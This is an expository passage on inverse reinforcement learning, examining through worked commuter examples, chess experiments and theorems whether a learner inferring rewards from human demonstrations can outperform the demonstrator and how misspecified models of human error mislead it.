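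A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once with its sign reversed. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature makes the guaranteed gain over the demonstrator zero, because any policy that beats the demonstrator on a feature loses by the same amount on its reversed copy. Equal weights on each feature and its copy also cancel, giving a reward of zero, under which every demonstrator is optimal. *EvIL* (2024) sets up the same kind of game for general classes of rewards, using Sion's extension of the minimax theorem. If such a class contains the zero reward, the learner is again guaranteed only to match the expert.

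To find a good mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy has the largest advantage over the demonstrator, finds the best policy for the new weights, and repeats. The final mixture draws equally on the policies from all rounds. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its true return is very likely to be at least the demonstrator's plus v\* − ε. The allowance ε has to cover sampling error and any mismatch between the true reward and the allowed ones. As in Brown and colleagues' theorem, even a small mismatch adds up over a long run. If v\* is smaller than ε, the mixture might not beat the demonstrator.

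Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simple motorway simulator with three features, which rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
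| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast demonstrator already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on all three features and the guaranteed gain was zero. The learner still halved the collisions without driving any slower, which is an improvement under any allowed reward with some weight on collisions.

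The learner got the same results with the bad demonstrator as with no demonstrations, so the improvement evidently came from the features. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that when v\* is positive, their policy "to some extent ignores the expert". They had also programmed the bad demonstrator to try to hit cars and leave the road. If the true reward is whatever the demonstrator is trying to obtain, the learner, which drove carefully, did much worse on it than the demonstrator. This shows that giving a feature the wrong sign can make the learner work against the demonstrator.

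Knowing the signs is not enough if the learner misjudges what its actions do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives two small driving examples. In the first, 90 percent of the time, a driver chooses the action that keeps a good distance from the car in front. A learner that knows distance is good chooses that action every time and scores 1, while the driver scores 0.9.

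In the second example, the right action depends on whether the car in front is braking. The driver can see its brake lights and always responds correctly, but the lights don't appear in the footage the learner studies. The footage shows a good distance after both actions, so the learner concludes that any policy will match the driver. If it always takes the same action, it is right only half the time and scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1. The method's guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator fails even though the sign was correct.

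### Training on the real reward

Some methods that learn from demonstrations beat the demonstrator because they also receive the real reward during training. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trained programs to play simplified Atari games. Each program saw its own score as it played and also had recordings of mediocre players. The recordings contained only the game states, so the program had to infer the players' actions.

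In Space Invaders, the recorded players scored 95. The program scored 115 with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. Three imitation methods without access to the game score failed to beat the recorded players. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that outperforming the expert requires an additional signal, which here is the game score.

The recordings still helped in four of the five games, where the program scored between 24 and 130 percent higher than the same kind of reinforcement learning without demonstrations, after equal amounts of practice. In the fifth, Freeway, they made little difference because ordinary reinforcement learning already did well. The program adjusted how much it relied on the recordings according to its own estimates of which actions would score best. In Space Invaders, its reliance rose for the first 1.5 million steps, then fell almost to zero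 by the end of training at 5 million steps.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also trained a learner that could not copy the expert's moves. The expert pushed a ball through a maze along straight lines, but the learner could push it only diagonally. The learner searched for its own paths to places the expert had passed through, and reached a score of 0.95 after 211,000 steps. Two learners without this search reached 0.83 after about 300,000. The learner received the real reward for its own diagonal moves, so it did not have to use a reward inferred from an expert that moved differently.

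## How a Boltzmann noise model predicts improvement

A learner that never receives the real reward needs other evidence of which choices were mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner can use how often the demonstrator makes each choice, which the optimality assumption ignores. A Boltzmann demonstrator makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot, so the frequency of an action measures how good it is.

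### A single decision

When there is only one decision to make, an action's value is just its reward, and the Boltzmann model gives the action's probability as

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) ln P(a) + constant

The learner estimates P(a) as the observed frequency of action a, so the inferred reward of a is the logarithm of that frequency, divided by beta, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

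More frequent actions have higher inferred rewards, so the best policy takes the most frequent action every time. Its predicted gain is the average amount by which the demonstrator's choices fall short of that action:

predicted gain = (1/β) × Σ P(a) ln(P_max / P(a))

Here Σ is a sum over the actions and P_max is the frequency of the most common one. Every action less common than the top one adds a positive amount to the sum, and the rest add zero. The predicted gain is therefore positive whenever the demonstrator varies their actions, unless they take all the available actions equally often, in which case the inferred rewards tie. The gain is small for a very consistent demonstrator. For example, someone who takes one route on 98 percent of mornings and each of two others on 1 percent has a predicted gain of 0.09/β.

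The formula fails for an action that never appears in the record, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine the expert's actions with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over rewards. A prior that favours moderate rewards keeps the value of an untried route finite, but the prior then largely determines that value.

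### The two commuters

In the table below, the constant is set so that route C has an inferred reward of zero.

| Demonstrator | β × inferred reward of A | of B | of C | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (60%, 30%, 10%) | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.387/β | +2.2 |
| Habitual (30%, 60%, 10%) | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.387/β | −0.6 |

For the noisy commuter, the sum in the formula is 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 6 = 0.387. The habitual commuter has the same predicted gain because the formula depends only on the list of frequencies, and theirs are the same numbers in a different order.

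The learner sends the noisy commuter down A every day, which earns 10 instead of 7.8. It sends the habitual commuter down B every day, which earns 6 instead of 6.6. The Boltzmann model does not fit the habitual commuter, whose most frequent choice is the wrong one, but the learner cannot tell this from the trips alone.

The noisy commuter, on the other hand, fits the model almost perfectly. With a beta of 0.179, the true rewards of 10, 6 and 0 would produce frequencies of 60.4, 29.5 and 10.1 percent.

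More data helps with this commuter, whereas it hurt the learner that assumed optimality. A learner that takes the most frequent recorded route, breaking ties at random, earns 7.8 on average after two recorded mornings and 8.35 after three, and its average approaches 10 as the record grows. With the habitual commuter, the same learner's average approaches 6, because a longer record makes it more likely to choose the wrong route.

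### Beta and the scale of the reward

Beta and the reward enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving beta leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can determine them separately. The noisy commuter's predicted gain is 0.387 if we set beta to 1, and 38.7 if we set it to 0.01. A beta of 0.179 gives 2.16, close to the true gain of 2.2, but we could pick that value only because we already knew the true rewards.

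So the data determine the direction of the change (take A more often) but not how much it is worth. This matters if, for example, always taking A requires a toll pass that costs the equivalent of 1 unit of reward per day. The pass is worth buying if beta is 0.179 but not if beta is 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with unlimited data and the wrong beta still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. A wrong beta is the only misspecification of the Boltzmann model that preserves this ranking. Their more lenient standard requires only that the inferred reward have the right optimal policies, and the model meets it for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

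The strict result requires one beta for the whole task. A driver who is careful at junctions but careless about lanes effectively has two betas. A learner that assumes a single beta will still identify the best action in each place, but it will underestimate how much the driver cares about lanes.

### Longer tasks

In a task with many steps, the Boltzmann model applies to the value of taking each action and then behaving optimally. The same calculation with logarithms gives the differences between these values within any one state.

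One reward that fits the behaviour assigns zero to the most frequent action in each state and (1/β) ln(P(a) / P_max) to every other action, where P(a) is the action's frequency in that state and P_max is the highest frequency there. These other values are all negative, so always taking the most frequent action has a return of zero, and no policy can do better. Other rewards fit the same behaviour, but they rank the policies in the same order.

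The predicted gain is the discounted sum of the single-decision gains in the states the demonstrator visits. If the noisy commuter faces the same choice every morning and the discount factor is 0.9, the sum is 0.387/β × 10 = 3.87/β.

The best policy under this inferred reward therefore always takes the action to which the cloned policy assigns the highest probability. In the demonstrator's own environment, the learner can obtain this policy without computing a reward.

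### The maximum-entropy model

In the maximum-entropy model, the bonus for randomness covers later choices as well as the current one. The bonus is a weight α times the policy's entropy H(π), which measures how random the policy's choices are and is zero for a deterministic policy. The demonstrator therefore maximises J(π, R) + αH(π). For a single decision, this is the Boltzmann model with α = 1/β.

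*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how the maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models differ in longer tasks, using three equally good paths between two places. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then fork, while path 3 is separate from the start. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the Boltzmann model, the first turn is a choice between two equally good directions, so path 3 has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

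So the most frequent action under the maximum-entropy model can be the wrong one. Suppose α is 1 and path 3 is better than each of the others by 0.5. The demonstrator still sets off towards the fork 55 percent of the time, because two paths go that way. From the same trips, a learner using the maximum-entropy model would correctly infer that path 3 is best, while one using the Boltzmann model would send everyone to the fork.

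The same 2008 paper compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90 percent of the driver's actual route on 53.0 percent of test trips, compared with 50.4 percent for the Boltzmann model and 43.1 percent for predicting the fastest route. This is modest evidence that the maximum-entropy model describes drivers better but, like the Google Maps figures, it is not evidence about whether a model can beat them.

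The 2008 method is exact only when actions have predictable results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that applying the method's formula where outcomes are random makes the modelled demonstrator too willing to take risky shortcuts, as if they could partly choose their luck. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. The results below concern this corrected version.

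### The zero gain returns

If the demonstrator maximises return plus the randomness bonus, the inferred reward has to satisfy

J(π, R̂) + αH(π) ≤ J(demonstrator, R̂) + αH(demonstrator) for every policy π

This is the optimality assumption with a bonus added to each side. A learner that trains its new policy on the same total, with the same α, can at best equal the demonstrator's score, so its predicted gain on that total is again zero.

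In the algorithm Gleave and Toyer describe, the learner starts with a guess at the reward weights and computes the policy that maximises return plus entropy. It then compares that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's, raising the weight of any feature the demonstrator has more of and lowering the weight of any they have less of. It repeats this until the feature counts match, so the fitted policy has the same true return as the demonstrator. With one feature per route, the policy fitted to the noisy commuter takes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 percent of mornings.

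A predicted gain appears only when the learner drops the bonus and maximises J(π, R̂) alone. Rearranging the inequality shows how large it can be:

J(π, R̂) − J(demonstrator, R̂) ≤ α × [H(demonstrator) − H(π)]

The noisy commuter's entropy is 0.898 and always taking A has zero entropy, so the predicted gain cannot exceed 0.898α. The predicted gain is 0.387α, the same as under the Boltzmann model.

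Whether this is a real improvement depends on why the commuter varies. If the variation is error, dropping the bonus removes nothing of value. But in the economists' model, which fits the trips equally well, the commuter varies for private reasons, and the 0.898α is the benefit of responding to them. Always taking A then gains 0.387α in average reward but gives up that 0.898α, a net loss of 0.511α. The same data and fitted rewards are thus consistent with either a gain or a larger loss, and the learner can predict the gain only by assuming that the variation is error.

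Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) wrote in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods can recover the best policy when demonstrations are slightly suboptimal, but in general cannot produce one much better than the demonstrations. That is right for a policy trained with the same bonus. It is too strong as a claim about the inferred reward, because a learner can drop the bonus, and a demonstrator who really does make Boltzmann mistakes can be far from optimal and still reveal the best action.

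### A case where dropping the bonus always helps

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) had already described a task where the optimal policy for the inferred reward can never be worse than the demonstrator. In this task, a simulated helicopter had to hover in place. They generated five short demonstration flights by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. The true cost grew with the square of the helicopter's deviations and control inputs.

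The learner fitted a quadratic cost using the maximum-entropy model, then computed the optimal controller for that cost without the bonus. Ziebart and colleagues report that such a controller always does at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost, and often better. A competing method, which searched for a cost that made the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such cost existed.

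The guarantee holds because, in this kind of task, the fitted policy adds random noise, centred on zero, to the optimal controller for the fitted cost. The fitted policy matches the demonstrator's average squared deviations and average squared inputs, so it has the same true cost. Removing the noise can only reduce those averages, so the true cost can't rise if larger averages are never better.

As with Syed and Schapire's features of known sign, the guarantee comes from ruling out some rewards in advance. The designer must know that the cost is quadratic and that wobbling is never desirable. Nobody knows anything comparable about the commuters' routes, where concentrating on the most frequent choice helped one commuter and hurt the other.

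### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A cloned policy that always takes its most likely action is easy to build, so researchers can test, without fitting a reward, whether removing variation helps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with chess. They trained models to predict the next characters in records of human games from Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but no player ratings and no evaluations of individual moves.

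They then varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model sticks to its top prediction. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. At 0.001, it nearly always plays the most likely move.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
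| 1500 | No higher than the players' limit |

An advantage of 450 points corresponds to an expected score of about 93 percent. The models' ratings are somewhat indirect, because they come from games against the chess engine Stockfish, whose own ratings came from playing other programs on Lichess. But Stockfish's ratings were uncertain by only about 45 to 60 points, which is too little to explain the result for the weakest players.

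Zhang and colleagues also proved that the low temperature is necessary in a simplified version of the problem, in which every expert faces the same situations. A perfect copy of a group of experts, played at a temperature of 1, earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the reward of the best expert. Lowering the temperature amounts to a vote. Suppose three experts each know the right move in a different third of positions and otherwise choose at random among ten moves. Each is right 40 percent of the time. In any position, the right move gets 40 percent of their combined choices and every wrong move gets under 7 percent, so the vote always picks the right move.

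Nearly all real positions after the opening are unique, so the most popular move in each cannot be found by counting. The model has to generalise from similar positions, and the experiment suggests that it does so well enough for errors to cancel.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate moves from 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger, as we would expect if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

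The model's move was Stockfish's first choice only 30 percent of the time at the low temperature, up from 23 percent at a temperature of 1. So the model improved even though its most frequent move was usually not the best one. A true gain only requires the most frequent action to be better than the demonstrator's average. If route B were worth 8 instead of 6, the habitual commuter would average 7.8 and gain 0.2 by always taking B, even though A would still be better.

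Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because stronger players' choices are less varied. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. They propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but not established. They also stress that the method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its human experts.

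In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a more recent chess model, about four times as large, on games between players rated 1800 or more, and had it always play its top-scoring legal move. It reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish, but Badanin cautions that ratings on this engine scale are not Lichess ratings. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the model outplays the people it learned from.

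Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent errors more directly, using simulated experts whose mistakes they could control. Each expert wrote paragraphs about a fictional world but knew only a fraction of the facts and held randomly drawn false beliefs in place of the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

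Each simulated expert repeated its own false beliefs every time, so more writing from one expert would not have exposed them. The errors cancelled only because the experts were wrong in different ways. About 20 agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were spread across many falsehoods. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can't reliably correct them.

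## Systematic mistakes and the limits of learning them from behaviour

A learner that fits the Boltzmann model sends the habitual commuter down route B every day, and the commuter's average true reward falls from 6.6 to 6. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which demonstrators mislead the model in this way.

### When the most frequent action is the best one

Their Theorem 3.1 applies to demonstrators who take every action at least occasionally. With unlimited data, a Boltzmann fit yields the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent.

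Both halves of the theorem hold because an action's inferred value rises with the logarithm of its frequency. The learner therefore always ranks the most frequent action highest, which is correct only where that action is the best one. How often the demonstrator is right does not matter by itself. The learner will identify the best of ten actions if the demonstrator picks it 11 percent of the time and each of the others slightly less than 10 percent, but not if the demonstrator picks it 49 percent of the time and one particular other action 50 percent.

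Getting the whole ordering of policies right is much harder. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about beta, though by Theorem 3.2 beta may depend on the reward, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake. Theorem 3.4 gives the same result for the maximum-entropy model, where the learner can be wrong only about α, the weight on randomness.

The ordering matters when the best policy is unavailable. Suppose a commuter takes A, B and C on 50, 40 and 10 percent of mornings, and the true rewards are still 10, 6 and 0. The learner correctly picks A, but it infers rewards of 1.61/β, 1.39/β and 0, which put B far too close to A. Suppose the commuter then has to choose between a travel pass for B and a cheaper pass that covers A on 70 percent of mornings and C on the rest. The cheaper pass gives an average true reward of 7 a day, and the pass for B gives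 6. Under the inferred rewards, the cheaper pass scores 1.13/β and the pass for B scores 1.39/β, so the learner wrongly recommends the pass for B.

A demonstrator can also fail the condition by planning with a different discount factor from the one the learner assumes. Suppose a reward of 5 is available now and a reward of 10 is five steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 5.9 today, so waiting is better. A demonstrator who discounts at 0.8 values it at only 3.3 and usually takes the 5. A learner that assumes 0.9 will then infer that the later reward is less than 8.5, when it is actually 10. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to this error in tasks where actions affect what happens next.

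### Procrastinators and short-sighted drivers

People's impatience is often both strong and inconsistent. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when day 30 arrives, they take the $100. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and it is one explanation of procrastination.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated how a learner would interpret procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she leaves it until the last one. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed her whole record to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared ended up only slightly above its starting value. A second learner, which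 allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared many such biases. It used simulated demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which is needed to check the learner's answer. Each simulated person planned with one part of the calculation altered. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some exaggerated their control over random events. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour in each of 20 small random tasks and had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing.

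A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise did far worse than one that knew the bias. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person in a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes that they considered both, and infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

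In many of the tests, a learner with only an approximate model of the bias still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. This was true of a learner given the type of bias but not its strength, and of one that modelled a short planning horizon as steep discounting.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one, if the learner knows the bias. They simulated drivers merging between two cars, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed:

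| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.39) | Return after optimising the inferred reward (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.856 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. This was a mistake, but a learner that understood the mistake could use it to infer what the driver wanted.

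### Consistent mistakes in a shared kitchen

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested noise models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. The goal of the game is known, so the test measured only how well each model predicted a player's next action. In all three kitchens, the standard noise model (in its maximum-entropy form) did no better than random guessing.

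Noise models treat every choice as an independent random draw, but Laidlaw and Dragan show players returning to the same situation several times in a game and making the same poor move each time. In those situations the most frequent action is the wrong one, so the condition in Theorem 3.1 fails.

Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π, R))

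Under this model, good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone who follows a slightly bad policy will probably keep following it. If a person takes a slow route to work on four mornings, the model predicts the same route on the fifth. The model predicted the Overcooked players' behaviour nearly as well as a cloned policy trained on far more human data, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

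Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to improve reward inference, but they left that for future work. When the reward is unknown, their model makes a habit mislead reward inference less, but still in the same direction. Four mornings on the same route count as roughly one decision instead of four, so they are weaker evidence that the person prefers that route, but still evidence.

### Guessing beta too high or too low

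A wrong beta is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theorem because the learner can rescale the reward to compensate. Many practical learners can't do this, because they choose from a fixed list of rewards and have little data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied such a learner, which had 1,000 rewards to choose from for a navigation task and only five demonstrations. Overestimating beta did much more damage than underestimating it.

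For example, suppose the learner watching the noisy commuter considers only two possible rewards, which it takes to be equally likely at the start. The true reward is 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C. The false one is 9, 10 and 8, which makes B the best option. The learner then sees ten trips, six on A, three on B and one on C.

| Assumed beta | Odds after ten trips |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (too low) | 2.5 to 1 for the true reward |
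| 0.179 (about right) | 6 to 1 for the true reward |
| 1 (too high) | More than 20,000 to 1 for the false reward |

With a beta of 1, the true reward implies a chance of less than 1 in 20,000 that the commuter takes C on any morning, so a single trip on C is enough to discredit that reward. Under the false reward, all the routes have similar values, so the trip is unsurprising. A beta that is too low only makes the learner less sure of the right answer.

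Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under the true reward, a mistake that loses an amount L has probability at most exp(−beta × L), so each mistake is stronger evidence against the true reward when the assumed beta is higher. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any beta. They therefore recommend assuming a lower beta when in doubt.

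The researchers also estimated beta from data by giving people a known goal and measuring how well they pursued it. In simulations, this reduced the harm from short-sightedness but not from optimism, and a learner that knew the exact bias often did far better. Seven volunteers then pursued five assigned goals in a grid with slippery controls. A beta estimated from four of the goals led to better inferences about the fifth than the usual default of 1. The study was small, and the researchers could tell mistakes from preferences only because they had assigned the goals.

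### How close the model has to be

No model of a human demonstrator will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

The discouraging result holds for any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of recorded demonstrations. However small a difference we allow between the model and the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator within that limit whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error in its parameters more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the model's predictions only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, the demonstrator's preference for those actions increases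 by a factor of a billion, but only if the true reward has an extreme value. The intervals are so narrow that the overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour differs from the model's predictions for the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving D halves the limit. The constant c must be positive, which requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, increasing chocolate's reward further must never make them choose vanilla more often.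 Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this rule fails, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted demonstrator, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the learner's model and the demonstrator. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 300. A D of 300 would allow the model to give the demonstrator's usual action a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The theorem also assumes that the data point to a single set of reward parameters. This excludes absurd alternatives like the huge rewards for wet parcels, which is why the result does not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount factor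 can be disastrous.

The experiments were more reassuring than the formula, because the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. This held in simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers moved its model from near-optimal play towards the players' actual behaviour.

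D compares what people do with what the model predicts for the true reward. These researchers could calculate it because they knew where the pad was, but a learner that does not know the true reward cannot. The learner can only check whether some combination of model and reward fits the behaviour, and many very different combinations may fit it perfectly.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Take the habitual commuter, and suppose that habit multiplies the Boltzmann weight of route B by some factor k. With the reward of C set to zero, the percentages of 30, 60 and 10 imply

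β r(A) = ln 3 and β r(B) = ln(6/k)

Every positive k fits the trips exactly. The best route is B if k is less than 2 and A if k is more than 2. The true rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit with a k of 3.1 and a beta of 0.11, but a k of 1, which makes B the best route, fits equally well. A longer record would make the percentages more precise but would not help determine k.

This is one case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward can explain any behaviour. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour. Three very crude planners can explain any behaviour at all:

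- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if each action the person takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0.
- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits if the reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the rest.
- An indifferent planner ignores the reward. It fits with a reward of zero everywhere.

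For the commuter who takes B every morning, the three explanations lead to very different advice:

| Planner | Inferred reward of A, B, C | Advice | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0, 1, 0 | Always take B | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 0, −1, 0 | Take A or C | 1 | 4 with A, −6 with C |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Take any route | 0 | 4, 0 or −6 |

Under the reward that goes with the greedy planner, the person's behaviour is also optimal in the long run, so this explanation amounts to assuming optimality and predicts a gain of zero. The anti-greedy planner predicts an improvement only because it treats everything the commuter does as a mistake. The learner would give the same advice to a commuter who took A every day, and that commuter would lose by following it.

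Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst shortfall possible in that environment. If no reward can be ruled out, the learner risks a shortfall that large.

### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue in three steps that preferring the simplest explanation will not single out the true planner and reward.

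First, applying the planner to the reward turns any explanation that fits into a description of the person's behaviour. This step takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.

Second, each crude explanation needs only that description and a few more lines. For example, we construct the indifferent planner by writing out the behaviour and adding an instruction to ignore the reward. All three are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

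Third, the true explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. It would also have to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases, which we can't determine from the behaviour alone.

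The second step holds only for programming languages that can express these operations briefly, and the third is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. But even if the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity could hardly distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the resulting explanation fits the behaviour just as well and is only slightly longer.

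Watching the person in more environments does not help either, because they could pursue the opposite of their reward in all of them. Hong and colleagues require c to be positive, which rules out the indifferent planner, whose behaviour doesn't respond to rewards. But a noisy planner that pursues the opposite of its reward can meet this condition as easily as a noisy rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation of behaviour could establish. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

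### Accurate prediction leads to mimicry

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. The learner would no longer have to predict anything, but it would still have to work out what the person wants, and Christiano thought nobody knew how to do this in general.

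A perfectly accurate model of a person, used to choose actions, does exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. Making the model more accurate, which is usually an improvement in machine learning, therefore cannot make it outperform the person. To do better, the learner has to discard some of the behaviour, and its model of human error determines which parts. Any improvement depends on that model, and predictive accuracy does not show whether the model is right. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

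The chess models that outplayed the people they learned from relied on an assumption about human error, so they are not a counterexample. Lowering their sampling temperature amounts to assuming that rare moves are usually the bad ones. That assumption was right for weak chess players, but it would be wrong for the habitual commuter, who makes the same mistake regularly.

A wrong explanation can even predict behaviour more accurately than one that is nearly right. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but it may score below 99 percent if its details are slightly wrong. A system that relied on the first model would find additional boring work for the person.

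Christiano's argument is weaker for narrow tasks. For driving from one place to another, a simple error model may be accurate enough, and we can check the results against arrival times and accidents. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where there is no such check.

### Learning mistakes from tasks with known rewards

One response is to first observe the person in tasks where we already know what they want. Suppose the habitual commuter also has a usual place for lunch, and we know how much they truly value each restaurant nearby. If their lunch choices show that habit multiplies the weight of the usual choice by 3.1, the learner can apply the same factor to the commute and correctly infer that A is the best route. This works only if the habit is about equally strong in both settings. If the lunch factor were only 1.5, the learner would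 still recommend B.

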